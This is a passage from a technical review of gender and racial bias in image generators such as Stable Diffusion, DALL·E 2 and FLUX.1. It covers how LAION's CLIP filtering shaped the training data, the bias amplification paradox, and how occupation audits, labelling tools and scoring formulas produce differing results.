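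The librarians also show that a prompt's text embedding does not fully predict the picture. Kuchlous and colleagues found that CLIP places "librarian" slightly closer to "male librarian" (0.962) than to "female librarian" (0.951). Yet Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses a CLIP text encoder, produced librarians who looked strongly feminine. The wording of the prompt or a difference between CLIP versions may partly explain this. But the denoiser also learned from pictures of librarians, and that learning can outweigh a small difference between text vectors.

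Kim and colleagues found that neutral changes in wording can sharply change the share of women generated for some occupations. They compared prompts for a photo of someone's face, a portrait photo, a photo of someone smiling and a photo of someone at work. If an occupation is near the turning point, a new wording can move it to the other side, and stronger guidance then pushes the share of women in the opposite direction.

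There is much less evidence on race. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures from Stable Diffusion 3 into White, Black, Asian and Indian figures, again using CLIP. The racial mix changed by an average of 20.2 points between the two most different guidance scales. As guidance increased, the largest group grew in pictures of authors but shrank in pictures of singers and scientists, while two groups grew in pictures of photographers. Kuchlous and colleagues specified white people in all their training pictures, and Wu and colleagues varied only gender, so neither study can show whether text embeddings have a similar effect on race.

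## Studies of the training data

Whether a model copies a skew or exaggerates it depends on who appears in its training pictures. Researchers can check this at least roughly for Stable Diffusion, because its developers used the public LAION collection. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues made the most detailed count so far in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), labelling about 200 million human figures in an early version of LAION. About 42 per cent looked like men and 35 per cent like women, and the rest were mixed or unclear.

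### From web pages to LAION

LAION's data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many pages include short descriptions of their images, called alt text, for search engines and the screen readers that blind people use. LAION's developers used these descriptions as captions. According to LAION, the pages used for LAION-400M date from 2014 to 2021.

Alt text often has little to do with the image, so the developers used OpenAI's CLIP as a filter. Their program computed the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each image and its text, and dropped every pair below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. The program also removed duplicates, tiny images and texts of fewer than five characters, which left 413 million pairs (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, *LAION-400M*, 2021).

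For LAION-5B, the larger collection that followed, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) lowered the CLIP filter's threshold to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for the rest. The filter removed about 90 per cent of 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of these. The LAION-5B paper recommends the collection for academic research only, and advises against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models' biases.

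### Whom the CLIP filter keeps

With such a filter, CLIP's associations affect which pictures of people remain. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested two captions on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption describing a portrait of an astronaut had a similarity of 0.28, and the one describing a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" had 0.31. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 would drop the accurate caption and keep the other. The researchers wrote the captions to provoke such a result, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

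Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, measured the filter's effect on DataComp, a web collection built much like LAION. They applied it to 12.8 million image-text pairs and kept the 30 per cent that matched best. In a sample of about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis software labelled 42.1 per cent more images male than female before filtering and 63.9 per cent more afterwards, so the male share rose from about 59 to 62 per cent. A second labelling method showed the male share rising from about 56 to 58 per cent.

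The filter kept young female faces more often than young male ones, but kept older men's faces more often than older women's. It removed faces labelled Asian most often, followed by White, Latino and Black ones. It also removed captions containing words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" more often than captions with other identity words. It kept captions with the word "person" more often when they also contained words for men than when they contained words for women.

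Hong and colleagues point out that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text, so CLIP's associations may not be the only cause of these differences.

### Labelling 200 million figures

LAION distributes links to images, and some links stop working, so Girrbach and colleagues' copy, from September 2022, holds 376 million of LAION-400M's image-text pairs. An object-detection program drew a box around each person it found. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5 per cent had correct boxes, 10 per cent had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5 per cent had at least one person without a box.

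To label gender, the researchers had three models that can interpret images sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, most of which had received the same label from all three models, to train and test a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole collection. The classifier was correct on 97.2 per cent of the test boxes, but boxes on which three models agree are probably easier to label than average. On two datasets with human labels, it was correct 95 and 90 per cent of the time.

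The researchers used a similar method for race and ethnicity, with seven categories. Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier. The classifier therefore agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, but people often disagree about these categories.

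The classifier labelled about 28 per cent of the boxes White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It found no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes, and labelled most of the rest White.

The researchers also searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. The table shows how much more or less often each group appeared with these words than expected from its share of the collection. A figure of +100 per cent means twice as often as expected.

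| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Men appeared with these crime-related words 57 per cent more often than expected. But the list includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "thief", and the count doesn't distinguish a suspect from a prosecutor or a victim. A model trained on these images and captions could still learn to associate the words with the people shown. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33 per cent of those for men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for women and 40 per cent for Middle Eastern people.

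Earlier audits relied mainly on text. In 2021, Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for "Latina" and found 37,769 matches, of which 28 per cent also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. For "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, the figure was 34 per cent. These percentages are rough because some of the terms also occur in harmless captions. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on millions of captions and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12 per cent higher in LAION-5B's English part than in LAION-400M. They suggest that LAION-5B's lower CLIP threshold may be one reason. Neither audit could determine what share of the people in the pictures were women.

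### How well the data predict the models

Girrbach and colleagues used their labels to compare the data with the models across 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions that contained it, kept those whose images showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then calculated the same share for pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable pictures per word and model.

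The researchers plotted one share against the other, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line. R², the proportion of the variation between words that the line accounts for, was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the photographs used to measure CLIP's associations. The researchers conclude that simple co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in these models.

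A high R² shows that the model's skews follow the same pattern as the data's, but the model's could be larger or smaller. The figure of 60 to 70 per cent is therefore not the share of the skew that comes from the data. Suppose that women appear in 50, 40 and 30 per cent of the training pictures for three roles, and in 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the generated ones. The points lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1, yet the model has doubled every deviation from an even split.

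The correlation also doesn't prove that the data caused the skew. Both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, and they use a CLIP text encoder trained on other web data. Still, such a close fit over more than 2,000 words would be surprising if the training pictures had little influence. The researchers' results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't white.

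### The amplification paradox

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the skews in LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pairs whose captions mentioned the occupation and generated 500 pictures from each of four neutral prompts. On average, version 1.4's pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. This is puzzling because the model is trained to fit those pictures.

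The researchers found much of the explanation in the captions. Training captions often name a person's gender, especially when it is the less common one for the job. In LAION, captions indicate gender for 68 per cent of female mechanics and 30 per cent of male ones. A neutral prompt such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" resembles the captions without gender words, which accompany pictures showing fewer women.

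Seshadri and colleagues illustrate this with engineers.

| Pictures of engineers | Women |
|---|---|
| All training pictures | 25% |
| Training pictures whose captions name a gender | 40% |
| Training pictures whose captions don't | 10% |
| Generated pictures | 10% |

The amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points when measured against all the training pictures, but |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0 when measured against only those whose captions name no gender. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses the drop from 25 to 10 per cent as its example of amplification.

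The paper's full results for engineers are less consistent. Women made up 20.6 per cent of engineers in the training pictures. When prompted for a photo of the face, version 1.5 generated 10.6 per cent women and version 1.4 only 2.6 per cent. The other three prompts gave less than 2 per cent in both versions. Even compared with the 10 per cent in captions without gender words, 2.6 per cent is an amplification of 7.4 points. The captions therefore explain only part of the gap for engineers in most cases.

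Across all occupations, the gap shrinks as the training captions become more like the prompts. The researchers excluded captions with gender words, selected the captions whose text embeddings were closest to the prompt's, and then combined the two methods. Selecting captions by their embeddings also helps with ambiguous words. For example, randomly chosen captions with "president" include heads of companies and clubs, whereas the model mostly draws heads of state.

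| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Those most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 points |

The last figure varies with the prompt, from 1.11 points for a photo of the face to 8.72 for "A portrait photo". Guidance may account for some of the remainder, since it can change the shares of men and women.

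In another test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. But many of those captions name a gender, which the model followed 98 per cent of the time. For captions without gender words, the amplification was 2.05 points, small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

These averages leave out occupations where the majority gender flips between the training data and the generated images, so low average amplification doesn't mean that the model reproduces the training data's gender ratio for every occupation. Women made up 65.2 per cent of the supervisors in the training sample but at most 18.3 per cent of those that version 1.4 generated from any of the four prompts. For surgeons, the share of women rose from 30.2 per cent in the training sample to 82.5 per cent with the prompt for a photo of the face.

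Prompts for an engineer nearly always produce a picture of a man, but much of this skew was already present in the training images whose captions resemble those prompts.

Roos and colleagues cited the mismatch between captions and prompts as a reason not to estimate a baseline for lawyers in LAION. The mismatch may also explain some of the variation that Girrbach and colleagues' fitted line doesn't account for, since they included captions with gender words but generated pictures from prompts without them.

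### OpenAI's filtering experiment

A more direct way to test the influence of training data is to change the data and retrain the model. OpenAI did this while preparing DALL·E 2. It had built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training set, and it checked them by training two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, and the model trained on filtered data produced almost exclusively men. OpenAI suggested that the data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Either would cause the filter to remove more pictures of women than of men.

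OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14 per cent less frequent and "man" 6 per cent less frequent. If the two words had started out equally common, the share with "woman" would have fallen from 50 to about 48 per cent. Such a small overall shift seems unlikely to turn a mixed set of executives into an almost entirely male one. The filter may have affected pictures of female executives more strongly, or something in training or sampling may have enlarged the difference. The post includes no count of the generated executives and no breakdown of the captions by occupation, so readers can't tell which.

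OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training to correct the imbalance. Its example starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photos, say 100 of each. If the filter removes 75 per cent of the dogs and 50 per cent of the cats, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain. Counting the error on each dog photo twice has the same effect as showing the model every dog photo twice, which restores the balance.

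In the real data, nobody has to specify which groups need more weight. A classifier looks at an image and estimates the probability P that it came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, given equal samples of both. The image's weight is then

w = P / (1 − P)

An image with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered set and 1/3 of the filtered set, so for a dog P = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and w = 1.5. For a cat, P is about 0.43 and w is 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat, as before. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories of images instead of learning the filter's exact rule.

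After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within 1 per cent of their original values, one slightly below and the other slightly above. OpenAI's post reverses the order of the two words when it restates the figures, so it is not entirely clear which word rose and which fell. Either way, the difference between the two changes shrank from 8 points to 2. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, its pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's.

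The method is meant only to undo the filter's effect. The unfiltered model already generated more male than female executives, so even a perfect correction would leave that skew in place. OpenAI later loosened the filter for DALL·E 3.

### Training on generated pictures

As generated pictures spread online, they end up in new training sets. If a model exaggerates a skew and the next model learns from its pictures, the skew could grow with each new model. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) simulated one round of this process in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from the caption of each photograph in MS-COCO and the larger CC3M. They then replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the photographs with these pictures and trained new models on the results.

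The skews did not grow consistently as the share of generated images rose. When OpenCLIP was tested on finding the right image for a caption, the gap in accuracy between age groups widened, while the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. In a test of how closely OpenCLIP groups the embeddings of people of the same gender, the difference between men and women shrank. About half of the OpenCLIP results showed no clear trend.

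The researchers also trained two captioning models and measured how easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the models' captions, compared with the original human captions. For one model, the measure rose from 1.1 with real photographs to 3.1 with only generated images. For the other, it was 2.2 in both cases.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the original photographs were already skewed, with 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women in MS-COCO's validation set, so replacing them with similarly skewed images would change little. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 blurred many faces, which may have hidden people's gender and age. If so, better image generators could remove this accidental protection.

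The researchers used the original captions as prompts for the replacements, which may also have limited the effect, since Seshadri and colleagues found almost no amplification under that condition. People who post generated pictures online may write shorter prompts that specify less. The researchers also didn't retrain an image generator, so the experiment can't show whether the share of women among generated engineers would fall from one generation of models to the next. It used fewer than 3 million pictures, compared with the billions in LAION.

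### Data that companies keep private

Studies that count what is in LAION's datasets cover only part of the data behind Stable Diffusion, because its CLIP text encoder learned from data that OpenAI never published. Public data can also become harder to study. Hong and colleagues recount that LAION took LAION-5B offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

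Birhane and colleagues write that independent auditors can't examine the training data of DALL·E 2 or of Google's Imagen and Parti. As with SDXL, outsiders therefore can't calculate how much these models amplify bias in their data. If a private model generates 10 per cent women for "engineer", the training pictures could have shown 10 per cent, 25 per cent or any other share. OpenAI has published how filtering changed the frequency of two words, but not how often women appeared in the pictures before filtering.

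A company could reveal more about its training data without releasing any pictures. OpenAI reported that counting keywords across hundreds of millions of captions took only a few minutes. A similar count could show how often "engineer" or "nurse" appears with words for women and men, though outsiders would still need labels for the pictures whose captions don't indicate gender.

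## Audits that prompt for occupations

Anyone with access to a model can ask it for pictures of doctors or mechanics and count who appears, even if the company keeps its training data private. Researchers call this test an audit, and it works on both downloadable models and commercial products. It measures a skew but doesn't reveal the cause, because any of the training pictures, the text encoder or the guidance scale could produce the same count.

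### How an audit works

Researchers put each job on a list into a neutral template, such as "a photo of a [job]". They generate many pictures per job using different random seeds and label the apparent gender or race of the person in each picture. Then they compare each group's share of the pictures with a benchmark.

The number of pictures limits the precision of an audit. With 100 pictures of a job, the margin of error on the share of women is up to 10 percentage points either way. With sets of nine pictures, a model that draws women 10 per cent of the time will produce only men in 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, of sets, so nine pictures of men are not enough to show that a model never draws women.

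The prompt template also affects the results. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. The choice of jobs affects any overall average, since even a model that matched the workforce perfectly would produce mostly men if most jobs on the list were male-dominated.

### Who labels the figures

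Most audits use software. DeepFace and FairFace analyse faces, while BLIP-2 and GPT-5-mini answer questions about a whole picture. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of several such programs with the judgments of ten human annotators on 1,000 generated pictures. The table shows how often three of the programs were correct.

| Program | Gender | Race | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
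| CLIP | 87.2% | 71.4% | 37.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4% | 77.1% | 69.6% |
| InternVL, after extra training on labelled faces | 100% | 98.6% | 95.2% |

Several of the experiments on guidance and text embeddings relied on CLIP, which got the gender wrong in about one picture in eight. If such errors are equally common in both directions, they make a skew look smaller. For example, a model that drew only women would appear to draw 87 per cent women. If CLIP mistakes women for men more often than the reverse, the results can overstate the share of men in pictures of a job.

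Accuracy also depends on the test pictures. Cho, Zala and Bansal report in *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL* that BLIP-2 agreed with a human judge on 99.2 per cent of generated figures, but the judge skipped any figure whose gender was unclear. BLIP-2 was right on only 82.4 per cent of a collection of real photographs.

Human raters avoid some of these errors but require much more work. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled 15,000 pictures themselves. They found no androgynous figures, and agreed unanimously on the few people whose surgical masks hid part of their faces. For *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) recruited nine raters of both genders and several racial backgrounds, used the majority label and left out pictures without a consensus. A diverse panel is most useful for labelling race, where people often disagree about the categories.

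Both approaches usually sort everyone into men and women, so these audits can't measure how often a model depicts non-binary people.

### Grouping pictures without assigning identities

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) compared pictures of workers, generated without naming an identity, with pictures from prompts that named one. The method doesn't assign a gender or race to anyone pictured.

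1. The researchers combined four gender phrases, including "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person", with 17 ethnicity options. This gave 68 prompts on the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", from which they generated 2,040 pictures.
2. A model that answers questions about images turned each picture into a vector. The question was about the person's appearance, so that the vector would focus on the person rather than the background.
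3. A clustering program sorted the 2,040 vectors into 24 groups of similar pictures.
4. The researchers then generated pictures for 146 jobs, with no identity in the prompt, and assigned each picture to one of the 24 groups.

One group, made up mainly of pictures from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender, received 40.1 per cent of the job pictures. The four largest groups with many pictures from prompts for women together received 25.5 per cent.

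This method can detect combinations of gender and race, such as a look typical of pictures of Black women, that separate counts of each would miss. But its groups depend on how the generators draw each identity. If a generator adds a headdress whenever the prompt names Native American people, a picture of a Native American engineer without one may end up in another group.

The researchers also use the categories, more loosely, to compare their results with labour statistics. They add up the groups in which "woman" was a prominent prompt word. Some of those groups also contain many pictures from prompts for non-binary people, so the total isn't an exact count of women.

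### One job, four yardsticks

In their study of bias amplification, Seshadri and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a photo of an engineer's face, and women made up 10.6 per cent of the engineers it generated. The table compares this figure with four others, including the workforce figure that Gupta and Brown use and two training-data figures from Seshadri and colleagues' samples of LAION.

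| Yardstick | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −39.4 points |
| US workforce, 2023 | 16% | −5.4 points |
| Training pictures of engineers | 20.6% | −10.0 points |
| Training pictures whose captions name no gender | about 10% | about +1 point |

The same pictures are therefore extremely skewed, somewhat skewed or not skewed, depending on the baseline. Comparing them with equal shares measures them against an ideal of representation. Comparing them with labour statistics shows whether they resemble the people who do the job, and comparing them with the training data shows whether the model changed the proportions it learned from.

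The direction of a measured skew can depend on the baseline. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 55 per cent of the teachers generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium were women, which is 5 points above an equal share but 19 points below women's share of US elementary teachers.

To compare generated images with labour statistics, auditors must match each prompt to an official occupation, but prompts are often vaguer than the official categories. In the United States, women make up about 29 per cent of janitors and building cleaners but 89 per cent of maids and housekeeping cleaners. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of the two, 46 per cent. For "scientist" they used 48 per cent, although women make up about 20 per cent of physicists and 75 per cent of psychologists.

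### The first audits

Cho and colleagues published one of the earliest audits, *DALL-Eval*, in 2022. They tested minDALL-E, an open model of the same type as DALL·E, because OpenAI had not released DALL·E's weights. They also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Karlo, an open model based on the unCLIP design. For each of 83 jobs, they generated nine images per model and compared the results with an equal split between groups.

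On a scale from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women), the averages were −0.25 for minDALL-E (about 38 per cent women), −0.22 for Karlo (about 39 per cent) and −0.42 for Stable Diffusion (about 29 per cent). These averages hide differences between jobs. Karlo's nine engineers were all men and its nine nurses all women, while minDALL-E produced one woman among the engineers and two men among the nurses. The models had different training data, so the differences between them can't be attributed to their designs.

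Skin tone hardly varied by job. Each of the three models produced images with an average skin tone between 5.1 and 5.2 on a ten-point scale from light to dark, and very light and very dark skin were rare. Later audits that label race rather than skin tone find mostly White figures, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

Luccioni and colleagues used their clustering method to test DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, with 210 pictures per job from each system. They divided the 146 jobs into fifths by the share of US workers in each job who are women. The table compares that share with the share of pictures in the clusters associated with the word "woman".

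| Jobs | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the workforce at both ends of the range but fell well short in the mixed jobs between them, while DALL·E 2 fell short throughout. In the fifth of jobs with the highest share of Black workers, 22.1 per cent of the workforce was Black, but only 16.8 per cent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's fell into the groups associated with the word "Black". The researchers could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's service, so they couldn't tell whether the company was altering their prompts.

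They also tested 11 popular models that other developers had made by training Stable Diffusion further. These models differed noticeably in how often they depicted women and Black people, and some improved on one measure but not the other. Further training can therefore change a model's skew.

The best-known early audit, Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images, with gender labelled by hand. Women made up 7 per cent of the generated doctors, compared with 39 per cent of doctors in the United States. For judges, the AI Incident Database records a figure of 3 per cent, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. In four low-paid jobs, including housekeeper and cashier, the share of women was higher in the images than in the national figures.

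The reporters also found that 70 per cent of the fast-food workers in the images had darker skin, although 70 per cent of US fast-food workers are White. This comparison is less exact than the one for gender because it uses skin-tone labels for the images and self-reported race for the real workers.

*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 all underrepresented women and Black people, and that the skews were larger than those in US labour statistics or Google's image results.

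### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer versions of Stable Diffusion do better. They generated 8,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium, using 20 jobs, five prompt templates and the same 20 random seeds for every combination. DeepFace labelled 76.4 per cent of the figures as men. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between women's share of the pictures and their share of the US workforce.

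| Model | All 20 jobs | Ten jobs associated with women |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −27.1 | −41.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −27.6 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | −31.2 | −45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | −20.4 | −26.0 |

Gupta and Brown summarise this as an average shortfall of 20 to 46 points, but the 46-point figure applies only to SDXL and the jobs associated with women. Across all jobs, the range is 20 to 31 points.

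The shortfall grew slightly up to SDXL and then shrank. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew more women as teachers and social workers, but 98 per cent of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88 per cent in the earlier versions. The share of figures labelled White rose from 56.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0 per cent in version 3.

For the jobs associated with women, DeepFace labelled 57.6 per cent of the figures as men. This apparent reversal of the stereotype was the most surprising result, because most other audits find that models exaggerate the stereotype for such jobs or roughly match the workforce.

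### The male nurses of SDXL

Several audits include nurses, so their results for that occupation can be compared directly. Gupta and Brown report that 40 per cent of SDXL's nurses were men. Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 SDXL nurses they labelled by hand. Sufian and colleagues' raters classified nearly all of SDXL's nurses as women. Using GPT-5-mini, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextBias* that 99 per cent were women.

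DeepFace is the most likely explanation. Gupta and Brown ran it with a setting that makes it return a label even when it can't find a face. They also generated 512 × 512 pixel pictures, while Vandewiele and colleagues used 1,024 × 1,024, which gives a classifier more facial detail. Several of Gupta and Brown's templates show people at work, where faces may be small.

If DeepFace mistook 40 per cent of women for men and made no errors with men, a labelled share of 57.6 per cent men would correspond to a true share of (57.6 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 29 per cent. Women would then make up 71 per cent of the people pictured in these jobs, still below their 81 per cent share of the workforce.

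An error rate that high in every job is unlikely. One of the two researchers checked 50 random pictures and disagreed with DeepFace on two, while the assumed error rate would have produced about eight disagreements. But 50 pictures spread over 20 jobs would include only two or three nurses, so the check could easily miss a problem with particular jobs. The reversal needs to be confirmed with hand-labelled pictures. At least 97 per cent of programmers and construction workers were men in every version, and these results agree much better with other audits.

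### Six open models in a hospital

Vandewiele and colleagues prompted six open models for pictures of people in five hospital jobs, using five wordings and generating 100 pictures for each combination. The table shows the average share of women.

| Job | FLUX.1 | HiDream-I1 | HunyuanImage 2.1 | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
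| Surgeon | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Cardiologist | 27% | 4% | 7% | 0% | 8% | 7% |
| Hospital director | 83% | 57% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 18% |
| Paramedic | 91% | 7% | 0% | 7% | 33% | 37% |

None of the 3,000 generated nurses was a man. For the other jobs, the gender split varied greatly between models. FLUX.1 reversed the stereotype of the male surgeon, with a share of women far above the 17 per cent that the researchers cite for the United Kingdom. Its gender split is much closer to equal than Qwen-Image's, but even further from that of the British workforce.

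FLUX.1's tendency to draw women doesn't extend to every senior role. Sufian and colleagues found that only 3 per cent of its corporate chief executives were women. The word "corporate" may have contributed, since Vandewiele and colleagues found that it made FLUX.1's figures more masculine. An audit of hospital directors alone would misrepresent how the model depicts people in charge.

### Commercial models

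In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial systems with 75 prompts. A third were for male-dominated jobs, a third for female-dominated jobs and a third for jobs not strongly associated with either gender. Each system was asked for one picture per prompt. The systems refused ten requests, which left 965 pictures.

| Jobs | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
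|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong association | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Female-dominated | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Men were overrepresented in all three categories, most of all in the jobs that men and women hold about equally. Contreras writes that the models generated fewer men in female-dominated jobs than the workforce figures would predict, but on average they generated more, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The models therefore exaggerated the male majority in male-dominated jobs and tended to draw men in general, but the results show no exaggeration of the female majority in female-dominated jobs.

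An AI system developed by Contreras's own company labelled the pictures. Its labels matched a human rater's on 96.4 per cent of a sample of 140. The labour figures are less reliable, because Contreras asked four language models to find them and used the median of their answers.

The differences between systems were large, but an overall average can hide them. Men appeared in 46.7 per cent of all pictures from Runway's Gen-4 and 48.6 per cent of those from Amazon's Nova Canvas. With Gen-4, however, men appeared in 96 per cent of pictures of male-dominated jobs and 4 per cent of those of female-dominated ones, while the figures for Nova Canvas were 64 and 37.5 per cent. With about 25 pictures per category, these figures are imprecise, but the difference between the two systems is too large to be chance.

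### Why BiasIG reaches a different verdict

Luo and colleagues used their benchmark, BiasIG, to test eight open models on 179 occupations, as well as on personal characteristics and relationships. They concluded that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were relatively balanced by sex but much weaker on racial diversity. The result for gender conflicts with the other audits, which found greater imbalance.

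Luo and colleagues and Gupta and Brown both tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so the choice of models doesn't explain why their results differ. SDXL has the best overall score of the eight models in BiasIG, but the largest gender skew in Gupta and Brown's audit.

The prompts are also an unlikely cause. BiasIG's neutral prompts, such as "a nurse", resemble Gupta and Brown's simplest template, and Luo and colleagues report little difference between scores for jobs and for other subjects. Their list of jobs is longer, but they compare the pictures for each prompt with that prompt's own standard, so a skew toward men among engineers doesn't offset a skew toward women among nurses.

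The audits probably disagree partly because they used different gender classifiers. BiasIG's classifier identified gender correctly in all 1,000 test pictures, whereas DeepFace seems to have labelled many female nurses as men. But SDXL's pictures were still skewed when Vandewiele and colleagues labelled them by hand, with men making up 97 per cent of the surgeons and women all of the nurses.

The scoring formula explains more. For each prompt, Luo and colleagues treat the groups' shares in the pictures as a vector p and the shares in the yardstick as a vector q, and compute

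S = ½ · (cosine similarity of p and q + 1)

A score of 1 means a perfect match. Because shares can't be negative, the cosine similarity can't fall below 0 and S can't fall below 0.5. With only two groups, S can be high even for extreme results. If every picture shows a man and the reference distribution is an equal split, the cosine similarity is 0.707 and S is 0.854.

The table gives four examples, with figures out of 100. The workforce shares come from Gupta and Brown, and the surgeon figures come from Vandewiele and colleagues' count of SDXL images.

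| Pictures | Yardstick | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 100% men | Workforce, 84% men | 99.1 |
| SDXL's surgeons, 97% men | Workforce, 78% men | 98.5 |
| Any job, 100% men | 50% men | 85.4 |
| Any job, 100% one race | Four races, 25% each | 75.0 |

A model that generated no female engineers would therefore score 99.1 out of 100. The formula gives gender skews scores in a narrow range near the top, and it allows lower scores for race because it uses four racial categories but only two genders. This explains part of the difference between the gender and race scores, so the high gender scores are compatible with the stereotypes that other researchers counted.

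The evidence that models lack racial variety is stronger. In Sufian and colleagues' audit, White people made up 76 to 95 per cent of SDXL's figures, depending on the job, and 60 to 85 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's. All of FLUX.1's chief executives were White. The dominant group varied between models, and sometimes between jobs. In nine of the ten jobs, 95 to 99 per cent of Qwen-Image's figures looked East Asian, while 98 per cent of its politicians looked White. Kandinsky 3.0 produced mostly White figures but depicted 75 per cent of caregivers as Black.

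Luo and colleagues also compared SDXL with three faster versions, which developers had trained to imitate it in fewer denoising steps. All three scored lower than SDXL (85.8 to 87.8, against 89.3), so an audit of the original model may not apply to a faster copy. The overall score combines gender, race and age, and doesn't show which of these got worse.

### Changing the wording or the setting

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the share of women in the images. When Vandewiele and colleagues asked FLUX.1 for a "beautiful portrait" of a surgeon, 95 per cent of the people shown were women, compared with 33 per cent for a "corporate portrait". With SDXL, 80 per cent of paramedics were women when the prompt included "beautiful" and 18 per cent when it included neither adjective. Qwen-Image's results hardly changed, except that "beautiful" produced some female paramedics. These results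 are averages over 100 pictures, so chance can't explain such large shifts.

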